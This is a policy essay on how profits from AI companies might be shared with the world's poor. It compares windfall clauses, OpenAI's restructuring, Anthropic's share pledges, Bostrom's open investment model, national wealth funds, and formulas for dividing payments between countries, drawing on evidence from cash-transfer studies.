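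A company earning $2 trillion a year, nearly eight times Nvidia's current rate, would owe about $171 billion. That includes $10.8 billion in the 1% bracket and 20% of the $800 billion above it. The total would just cover the targeted payments that Sahoo and colleagues costed for 23 countries with half of the world's poor. A single company would have to earn about $2.6 trillion a year, ten times Nvidia's rate, to pay a dollar a day to 800 million people.

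The jump from 1% to 20% would make this income very unsteady. If the company's profit fell by a quarter, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, its payment would fall by nearly 60%, from $171 billion to $71 billion. The clause would also collect much less if several companies shared the profits. Two companies earning $1 trillion each would together owe $17.6 billion, about a tenth of what one company would owe on the same total. Twenty companies earning $100 billion each would owe nothing. A windfall clause is therefore insurance against one company capturing an enormous share of the world economy. It would do little for poorer countries in a competitive AI market, although their people might benefit from lower prices.

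Whether a windfall clause would cover Nvidia depends on its wording. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI, and they write mainly about AI developers. Nvidia supplies those developers and could argue that the breakthroughs belong to its customers. Dennis and colleagues, however, include chip suppliers among the companies that might share their proceeds.

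Leaving out chipmakers would exclude some of the largest profits in the industry. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would owe anything today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Cash flow differs from profit, but even twice that amount is only about a fifteenth of the threshold. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's losses were still widening in August.

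### Whether directors may sign away a windfall

Directors of an American company have a fiduciary duty to act in the company's best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away a fifth of all profits above $1.2 trillion need not breach this duty, though it appears to. American courts, they say, give directors wide discretion over gifts that may benefit the company indirectly, and judge a decision by what the directors could have known when they made it.

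They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at a fixed low price. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. By 2013 Zuckerberg had gained more than $5.3 billion from the options. That would have been an absurd salary for running a small start-up, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

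Signing a windfall clause was similarly cheap in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discounted future money at 10% a year and put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their stated inputs give closer to $1.1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either sum.

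This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion now sees a 20% chance that it will owe $171 billion a year, starting in ten years. At the same discount rate, the expected cost of signing would be about $145 billion, nearly a tenth of the company's value. Its directors might still argue that the promise would win over regulators, customers and recruits, but they could no longer call it cheap. Dennis and colleagues doubt that a better public image would outweigh such large obligations. Signing is therefore now hardest to justify for the companies most likely to owe money, and no leading AI company appears to have signed.

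Another objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, and suggest reducing a company's payment under the clause if that payment and its taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit. They favour the clause because a few company boards could adopt it without a political majority, and because the money could cross borders more easily than most tax revenue.

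Their answer to evasion is weaker. Careful drafting might close some loopholes, but they acknowledge that the clause probably can't by itself deal with a company determined to break its pledge. A company could also legally delay its profits by spending more. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company that keeps reinvesting on that scale could become very powerful before it reports a profit large enough to share.

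### What became of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI once had a similar promise in its structure. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. This worked like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%. Dennis and colleagues noted that by early 2025 OpenAI was planning to drop this structure to attract investors.

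In October 2025, OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a large stake in the company.

The foundation gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a share of any returns. Suppose the old cap had limited investors' total returns to $1 trillion and the foundation now owns a quarter of the company. If OpenAI returned $500 billion to its owners, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap but would get $125 billion from its shares. If OpenAI returned $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the cap but would get $1.25 trillion from its shares. The cap would have been better for the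 foundation only if total returns exceeded about $1.3 trillion.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

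The comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation had held its new stake for only two months and shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than listed ones. OpenAI plans to list by 2027, and at the restructuring it announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks. Paying out 4% of the foundation's holdings each year would amount to $6.7 billion annually, more than twice the UN fund's whole target. But the foundation's mission to benefit humanity doesn't commit it to spending any particular amount in poorer countries.

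OpenAI's experience is a warning about profit pledges, because the company removed its cap on investors' profits as investors began to take the prospect of huge returns seriously. OpenAI's charity still received something. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had to be satisfied before the restructuring could go ahead. A government in Malawi or Niger hoping for a share of the profits above the cap had no such official to defend its interests.

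### Anthropic's structure and pledges

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty does not set an amount the company must give away.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate pledge in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. None of the shares may be used to fund lobbying or political donations.

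Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the stock market filing the company made eight days later. According to the filing, Anthropic has contributed 846,840,960 shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026), which made the fund's holding worth about $70 billion.

The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the $83 offer price. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so that a brief spike doesn't count. The first three milestones would be about $125, $187 and $280. If Anthropic reached all three and the board approved every addition, the fund would own about 11% of a company worth around $5 trillion, a stake worth more than $500 billion.

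This plan avoids two weaknesses of the windfall clause. Anthropic has already contributed the first shares, and later additions depend on the share price, so heavy spending on data centres wouldn't cancel them just by reducing profits. But the board may decline to add any more. The fund is also Anthropic's wholly owned subsidiary, so the shares have not yet gone to anyone outside the company. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides who receives money.

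Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good through the new fund and older pledges. Its co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares, and about half of its employees pledge shares that the company matches. At the listing price, 20% of the company would be worth around $300 billion, about a hundred times the UN fund's target. Anthropic has not said how much of this, if any, will go to people outside the United States.

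ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) suggests that pressure to deliver profits after the listing will test Anthropic's commitments. But outside shareholders can apply only limited pressure through their votes. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and the general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This structure partly protects the company from impatient investors, but it gives no vote to the people the fund might help.

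### Buying shares for the world

A group of governments could also buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, from chip designers to developers, and distribute the dividends internationally. Dennis and colleagues describe this scheme as a multilateral version of an AI Growth Bond, an idea they take from Casey, Roy and Rockall (2024). The payouts would depend on what the shares earned, unlike the fixed interest on an ordinary bond.

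Donated shares transfer wealth from a company's owners to the fund, but if the fund buys shares at the market price, the owners give up nothing and the governments that supplied the money are the real donors. Five percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion costs $75 billion. Governments that have contributed nothing to the UN's $3 billion fund are unlikely to provide 25 times as much for shares. Buying newly issued shares would also help the company pay for more data centres. A government that wanted AI to develop more slowly could avoid this by buying from existing shareholders.

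The scheme's main attraction is that it would insure against economic disruption from AI. Dennis and colleagues expect the fund to be worth most when disruption is greatest, because its value would rise and fall with that of AI companies. That seems likely if a few companies dominate the market. But AI could also put people out of work while earning its makers very little. If competition keeps driving down prices, an insurer in London may replace a typist in Dhaka with a system that costs almost nothing. The insurer would save money, but the AI company's shares may hardly move. A fund that also owned shares in companies that use AI would give better protection.

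Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their earnings, so the fund might receive no dividends for years. To pay anyone during that time, it would have to sell a few shares each year, which would slowly shrink its stake.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) treats share ownership as a way to govern AI as well as to spread its profits. He has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable enough to transform economies and national security. Under his model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The host state would still regulate the companies but promise not to expropriate them.

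Bostrom mainly compares wide ownership of AI companies with a nationalised American project. He thinks wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a personal reason to protect the companies, and might make rival states slightly less desperate to build AGI first. He doesn't expect it to persuade those states to abandon their own projects now. The model's practical advantage is that it relies on existing company law and property rights.

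#### Separating profits from votes

Companies can issue several classes of shares. In Bostrom's three-class example, every share has the same claim on profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders.

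Suppose a company issued a billion Class A shares, 100 million Class B shares and one million Class C shares. Each class would have a billion votes, or a third of the total. But Class A would receive about 91% of the profits, Class B 9% and Class C less than 0.1%. A host state could therefore share most of the profits with foreigners without giving them control of the company.

Investors in Anthropic have accepted such a split between profits and votes. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. The founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote but no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. A benefit-sharing fund with similar non-voting shares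 would have no say in the company, but it could sell them to people who wanted votes.

Bostrom also suggests a limit on foreign ownership, such as 20% for any one country. This would stop a rival power from buying control but wouldn't ensure that ownership was widely spread, since five rich countries could still own all the shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 20% stake would cost $300 billion, so the limit would matter to China or a large Gulf investment fund but not to Niger, which couldn't afford a stake that large.

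#### Testing the comparison of inequality

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than nationalisation because its Gini coefficient would be lower. This coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. He gets 0.96 for an American national project, generously assuming that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any.

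The second figure follows from the assumption. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so 95.8% of people own nothing, and the Gini coefficient is 0.958. The first figure is closer to a guess. Bostrom starts from a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it slightly because financial assets are more concentrated. But many people own a house, some land or a little cash without owning any shares, so the figure could be much higher.

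We can check the comparison with a formula. If a fraction n of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − n(1 − g). A value of 0.8 for g seems reasonable for such unequally held assets.

| People who own any shares, directly or through a pension | World Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.96 |
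| 10% | 0.98 |

On this assumption, Bostrom's estimate requires 40% to 50% of all people, children included, to own shares. If only 20% do, open investment is exactly as unequal as nationalisation, and if 10% do, it is more unequal. But the owners would live in many countries, whose governments would tax their dividends and could spend the revenue on people who own no shares. Bostrom also doubts that a nationalised project would give every American an equal stake. His case for open investment is therefore stronger on geographical spread than on inequality between individuals.

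People without savings would receive nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. But giving 800 million poor people $100 of shares each would cost $80 billion, and a 4% yearly payout would bring each person only $4 a year.

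Donated shares could do more. If the nationalised project set aside 5% of its profits for everyone in the world equally, the Gini coefficient of its profit distribution would fall from 0.96 to 0.91, within the range Bostrom estimates for open investment. The poorest half of humanity would then receive 2.5% of the profits. People who care about inequality should therefore consider how a company or government shares its stake at least as carefully as whether foreigners may buy shares.

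### A bad year for a fund with 5%

A fund that depends on AI shares replaces the risk that donors will stop giving with the risk that share prices will fall. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading. They ended the week at $88.91. That fall cut the value of the Public Benefit Fund's holding by about $7 billion, more than twice the target of the UN's proposed fund.

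Expectations can change by much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, down from an expected $2 trillion. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). A designer who had budgeted on the higher figures would have overestimated the value of 5% stakes in the two companies by a total of $32.5 billion.

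Suppose a fund owns 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $75 billion. Because the company pays no dividend, the fund sells 4% of its shares to pay recipients $3 billion, leaving it with $72 billion. The share price then falls by 25%, about as much as an index of chip companies fell over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The fund now has $54 billion, and next year's payment depends on its spending rule.

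| Spending rule | Payment before the fall | Payment after the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of current value | $3 billion | $2.16 billion | −28% |
| 4% of the average value over three years | $3 billion | $2.72 billion | −9% |
| The same sum every year | $3 billion | $3 billion | 0% |

The middle row assumes that the fund was worth $75 billion in each of the two previous years. Under the first rule, recipients would suffer a larger cut than the record fall in foreign aid in 2025. The third rule protects recipients at first, but the fund has to sell 5.6% of its remaining shares while they are cheap, and could run out of money if prices stayed low. Averaging gives recipients more time to adjust, though their payments would keep falling if the shares didn't recover.

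The fund could reduce the risk further by selling some of its AI shares and buying a mix of other assets. Norway spreads its oil wealth across thousands of companies for similar reasons. But a diversified fund would miss much of the gain if one AI company took over a large part of the economy, which is the outcome the windfall clause was designed for. A reasonable compromise would be to keep some AI shares as insurance and diversify enough of the rest to cover clinics and cash payments that have to continue in bad years.

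Paying the world's poorest people a dollar a day would require an endowment of $7.3 trillion. The leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are together worth about $2.75 trillion, so a fund that owned all of both companies would still be about $4.5 trillion short.

### National funds that pay only citizens

The ownership proposals with the most political support in 2026 would benefit Americans. In an April policy paper, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every US citizen a share of the gains from AI, as PYMNTS reports. Quartz (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues had sketched a version in which major American AI companies would each contribute 5% of their shares. They modeled it on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether the other companies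 would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

President Trump has expressed interest in an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares to a national wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Vice President JD Vance prefers a less drastic version in which the government would buy some shares, according to the Manhattan Institute, which opposes both plans. The Trump administration has already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, the American Action Forum reports.

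Five percent of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $137 billion. A 4% annual payout would yield $5.5 billion, or about $16 per American if shared within the United States and 67 cents per person if shared worldwide. Adding Google and Meta would make the payments considerably larger, but they would still be small next to the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024. Prospect cites that figure in doubting that such a fund could replace lost wages.

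The same $5.5 billion would help people much more in a few poor countries, where it could pay about 15 million people a dollar a day, than as $16 for each American. But American politicians need American votes, and if asked why foreigners should receive nothing, they can point out that Alaska doesn't send its oil dividends to people in other states. Congress could still reserve a tenth of a national fund's payouts for poorer countries, which would raise $550 million and cost each American about $1.60 a year.

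Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warns that a government with shares in AI companies might be less willing to enforce rules when doing so would lower the value of its stake, Latitude Media reports. The same conflict of interest could arise with an international fund if its member states also helped to set safety standards. A national fund would also make benefit-sharing harder, because an international levy on AI companies would reduce the value of the American public's shares, giving every citizen who received a dividend a small financial reason to oppose the levy.

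## Deciding what is paid out, to whom and through whom

Once a scheme has money for people abroad, it must decide what to send, how to divide it between countries and whom to pay. Recipient governments are most likely to object to the decision about whom to pay, because it determines whether they control the money.

### Cash, model access and computing power

| | Cash | Model access through an API | Computing power |
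|---|---|---|---|
| Use to the recipient | Buys almost anything on sale | Limited to what the model can do and its owner allows | Can run, adapt or train models, given engineers and electricity |
| Security risk | Indirect, since money can buy chips or weapons | Misuse, which the owner can monitor | Highest, since enough chips can train a new model |
| Cost to the giver | The full sum | Low per use, and falling | High, and chips need replacing |
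| Withdrawal | The giver can stop future payments only | Immediate | Immediate for cloud time, difficult for installed chips |

Cash lets the recipient correct the planner's mistakes. If a fund gives Niger's health ministry $5 million of credits for an AI diagnosis service and half the clinics have no electricity, many of the credits will be wasted. With $5 million in cash, the ministry could buy solar panels first. But cash buys AI only if someone is willing and allowed to sell it. Export controls may prevent a government from buying advanced chips at any price, and then a permit to import them can be worth more than the money.

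Computing power has a narrower range of uses, though Dennis and colleagues note that the same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. A university with good engineers might want direct use of the hardware, while a farming ministry might benefit more from a cloud service with ready-made tools.

This flexibility also makes computing power the riskiest thing to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Manufacturers might also build controls into future chips, though that needs much more research. Either safeguard could let a foreign company see some of what the recipient is computing, which a tax authority or an army may find unacceptable. Cash has a less visible security risk, because a government that receives $400 million for clinics can move the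 same amount of its own money from clinics to the army.

Computing power is expensive to provide. At an assumed $50,000 per installed chip, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips. If they last five years, replacing them costs $200 million a year. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they need 30 megawatts of steady power, roughly a twentieth of Malawi's generating capacity. The same $1 billion would pay 2.7 million people a dollar a day for a year.

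Model access is much cheaper, because a company that already runs a model can serve one more user for little more than the cost of the computing. It could therefore offer poorer countries a discount, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. But Dennis and colleagues point out that customers in rich countries could get the lower price by using a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. Strict identity checks would limit this but would also shut out people without identity documents.

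A provider can end API access or cloud time within minutes, whereas a country that receives cash keeps whatever it has already bought. Chips in a recipient's own data centre are hard to repossess, but they go out of date within a few years, and the giver can refuse to supply new ones.

Cash is the best default for a scheme meant to reduce poverty. Access and computing power make more sense where recipients couldn't buy them, because export controls block sales or no company serves their market.

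### What the United States and China are offering

Neither of the main host states is offering poorer countries a share of its AI profits in cash. The United States is mainly offering to sell them technology. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to put together complete AI packages for foreign buyers, covering hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), an American company must lead each group, and at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. No member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

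The rules include a small exception for countries that want their own technology. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its home country. India could therefore ask for an Indian company's model in its package, but the exception wouldn't cover that model in a package for Kenya.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The packages also get faster export-control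 reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but the call for proposals does not guarantee a licence or a loan. Dennis and colleagues found that the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million in export finance for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

Most of this is ordinary commerce with diplomatic help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government may approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. A separate agreement in November allows the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar, one of the world's richest countries per person, can afford the chips but needed Washington's permission to buy them.

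The US government can also withhold permission to export chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the same month, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could. The rule also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A recipient has limited control over its own data centre if the supplier's government decides which customers it may serve.

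China's offer relies more on training and diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). One of its aims is to widen access to AI technologies and services. At least five more countries, including Togo and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The founders include Brazil and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global (2026), and both now need licences for American chips.

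The specific promises are modest. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) announces 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about seven for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Good storm warnings can save many lives at little cost. Xi offered no money. A government plan published the same day also promises "inclusive access to AI computing power", according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

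China's free models may matter more to poorer countries than the training places. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer describes the models' popularity as an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She thinks the new organisation's offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts of this kind, particularly to countries that can't afford the best American models. But she wants to see more countries join before calling it a success. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor, mentions media reports that China may restrict access to its open models. A country that had already downloaded one could keep using it but might not get the next version.

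Neither offer includes a formula for who gets what. American officials will look most favourably on packages for markets with proven demand, where they can influence a choice between American technology and a rival's, so Malawi is unlikely to come first. Chinese officials can choose which 30 countries get the weather system.

### Dividing the money between countries

A published formula would leave less to officials' discretion. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), as part of a plan for a project owned by several governments. He would reserve 10% of the project's shares for countries in good standing, chiefly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Half of these shares would go to the countries equally and half in proportion to population.

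Suppose the project distributes $1 trillion of profit in a year, nearly four times what Nvidia currently earns, and all the world's 190 or so states are in good standing, with 8 billion people between them. The reserved shares would receive $100 billion, more than half of what rich countries gave in aid in 2025. Each state would get

$50 billion/190 + population × ($50 billion/8 billion) = $263 million + $6.25 per person.

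A state of 10,000 people, about the population of Tuvalu, would get roughly $26,300 per person, while a state of 1.4 billion would get $6.44 per person. Tuvalu's payment would be around four times its yearly economic output. The nearly 40 UN members with fewer than a million people each, about 12 million people in total, would together receive about $10 billion, slightly more than India.

MacAskill's formula gives more than a rule based on population alone to every state with fewer than 42 million people, the average population of 190 states. About four-fifths of states are smaller than that. If every state had one vote, these smaller states would probably approve the equal share and might ask for a bigger one, even though most of the world's people live in larger countries.

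There is a good argument for some equal payment to every state, since basic AI capacity doesn't cost 100 times as much in a country with 100 times as many people. But the UN's proposed AI fund might provide roughly $33 million per country for this purpose, only an eighth of the $263 million equal share. Equal payments also reward secession. If one of the 190 states split in two, the halves would together collect $524 million in equal shares, at the other states' expense.

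A cap would remove the worst anomalies. If no state's equal share could exceed $500 per resident, Tuvalu would receive about $5 million from that half of the money, while Malawi, with 22 million people, would still get the full $263 million.

Because the total is fixed, excluding one country raises the others' payments. If India lost its good standing, the population payment would rise from $6.25 to $7.58 per person everywhere else. This would give recipients a small financial reason to want each other excluded, unless the project kept the forfeited money in reserve.

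#### What weighting by poverty would change

Payments under MacAskill's formula do not depend on income. Monaco, with about 39,000 mostly wealthy residents, would receive $6,750 per person, and Malawi $18. The table compares his formula with two other ways of dividing the same $100 billion. The last column shows the result of dividing the money equally among the 824 million people the World Bank counts as extremely poor, which comes to $121 each. Its figures are based on the assumption, roughly in line with recent estimates, that three-quarters of Malawians, 5% of Indians and nobody in China or Monaco are extremely poor.

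| State | MacAskill's formula | By population | By number of extremely poor people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | $263 million | $0.5 million | Nothing |
| Malawi | $401 million | $275 million | $2.0 billion |
| India | $9.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| China | $9.0 billion | $17.5 billion | Nothing |

Weighting payments by poverty would multiply Malawi's by five, barely change India's and eliminate China's $9 billion. That is defensible on grounds of need, but the scheme would then have no money to offer China in return for limits on its AI. A compromise would split half the money equally among countries, as MacAskill's formula does, and divide the other half according to how many poor people each country has. Malawi would then get about $1.3 billion and China $263 million.

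Even if the entire $100 billion went to extremely poor people, each would receive only 33 cents a day. The formula can direct a fixed sum to the people who need it most, but it can't make up for a small budget.

Estimating how many Malawians are poor is easier than identifying every poor family, because a survey of several thousand households is enough. But tying payments to that estimate creates an awkward incentive, since a government that lifted a million people just above the poverty line would lose $121 million a year. Averaging the count over several years would make the loss more gradual.

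Average income is a smoother measure. If y is a country's income per person, a scheme could make the payment per person proportional to 1/yᵃ, with a larger a favouring poorer countries more strongly. With a = 1, halving a country's income doubles its payment per person. Someone in Malawi, where average income is roughly $600, would then get about 22 times as much as someone in China, where it is around $13,500. The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poor countries, uses an exponent of 0.125 when it divides money among its borrowers. At that value, the person in Malawi would get about one and a half times as much. The Association can use a weak adjustment because it excludes richer countries from the start. It gives much more weight to its own scores of each government's policies, which recipients may resent as outside interference.

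Powerful states could also insist on a formula that favours large economies. In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund issued $650 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. It divided them among members in proportion to their quotas, which largely reflect the size of their economies. Low-income countries got about $21 billion, or 3%.

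### Whether outsiders may pay a country's citizens

Under MacAskill's formula, Malawi would be due about $400 million a year. Its government has a reasonable case for receiving the money directly. Divided among citizens, it would come to about $18 each, which won't build a power line or train a surgeon, but a national budget can pay for both. Voters can also remove a government that spends badly, while they have no such power over the board of a foreign fund.

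Direct payments could also give outsiders troubling influence. To pay millions of people, a fund needs their names, their phone or bank details and a way to check who they are. A foreign government that controlled the fund could raise the payments before an election in the recipient country, or threaten to stop them if a party it opposed won. In practice the fund needs the recipient government's consent anyway, because that government licenses the banks and phone companies that would deliver the money.

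The opposing worry is that rulers will keep the money. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compared World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with deposits from those countries in offshore financial centres such as Switzerland. When the payments arrived, these deposits rose by an amount equal to about 7.5% of the aid. Deposits in other foreign banks didn't rise in the same way, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. The estimate leaves out money that officials spent on property or kept at home. Still, it suggests that most aid did not end up in foreign accounts, so it doesn't justify bypassing every government.

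Oil revenue may be a closer comparison than aid, because it can be very large and is usually not audited by a donor. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Andersen, Johannesen and two colleagues estimated that about 15% of oil windfalls in autocracies ended up in offshore accounts. They found no comparable effect in countries where institutions restrained the rulers.

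Money can disappear in a democracy too. Some Brazilian towns receive large royalties because oil companies happened to find oil off their coasts. Caselli and Michaels compared them with other towns in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013). The oil towns reported much higher spending on housing, education, health and transport, but residents' living conditions improved far less than would be expected from that spending, if at all. An AI fund that checked only whether a ministry had spent its money on schools could wrongly conclude that the money had improved education.

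In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian used Nigeria's experience to argue for sharing oil revenue equally among citizens instead. Nigeria had earned about $350 billion from oil since 1965, at 1995 prices, yet the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36% in 1970 to nearly 70% in 2000. They argued that if the government wasted most of the revenue, direct payment would leave citizens with far more, and that even if it wasted none, people would be hard to convince of that.

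### What happens when people receive the money directly

The best evidence that direct payments work comes from western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues randomly chose which of 653 villages took part, and reported the results in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The money amounted to more than 15% of the local economy, so the trial could measure the effects on the whole area. Recipients ate better and owned more. Their neighbours, who got nothing, also became better off as local businesses sold more. Each dollar given raised local income by about $2.50, and prices rose by only about 0.1%.

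A later study of the same villages found that deaths before the age of one fell by 48%. The effect was strongest for families who lived near a hospital with doctors, where mothers could use the money to get care. Cash therefore worked best alongside public services, which is a reason to pay some of the benefit-sharing money through the national budget.

However, transfers sometimes raise local prices. In remote villages in the Philippines where most families received government transfers, the price of foods such as eggs rose, and children's growth suffered in families outside the programme. Paying everyone in such a village would at least compensate them for higher prices, whereas paying only the poorest might harm families just above the cut-off.

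How long recipients expect the money to last also affects what they do with it. In another GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, some villages received a basic income of about 75 cents a day per adult for two years, and others received the same daily sum with a promise of 12 years. A third set received roughly the two-year total as a lump sum. *Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, reports that after about two years, people with the 12-year promise or the lump sum had started more businesses than people who expected only two years of small payments. None of the groups worked less overall, though many people moved from wage labour into self-employment.

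Delivery costs matter when payments are small. If each transfer costs 50 cents, twelve monthly payments would use up a third of a Malawian's $18 a year, while a single yearly payment would use up less than 3%. Another option is to pay households larger sums in turn. Malawi has roughly five million households, so its $400 million a year could give each of them $1,000 about once every 12 years, before delivery costs. With the $2 billion a year it would get under the poverty weighting, this would take two and a half years.

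At that scale, though, the Kenyan results might not hold. Two billion dollars would be a large addition to Malawi's economy, and it would arrive in foreign currency. Malawi's currency could strengthen, making its tobacco and tea harder to sell abroad. The trial could not test for this because its villages were too small a part of Kenya's economy to affect the currency.

#### Citizens' dividends from oil

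Alaska's oil fund has paid nearly all the state's residents an equal dividend every year since 1982. Jones and Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with that in similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is some evidence that an AI dividend would not make people stop working, but Alaska's dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far less than most residents could live on.

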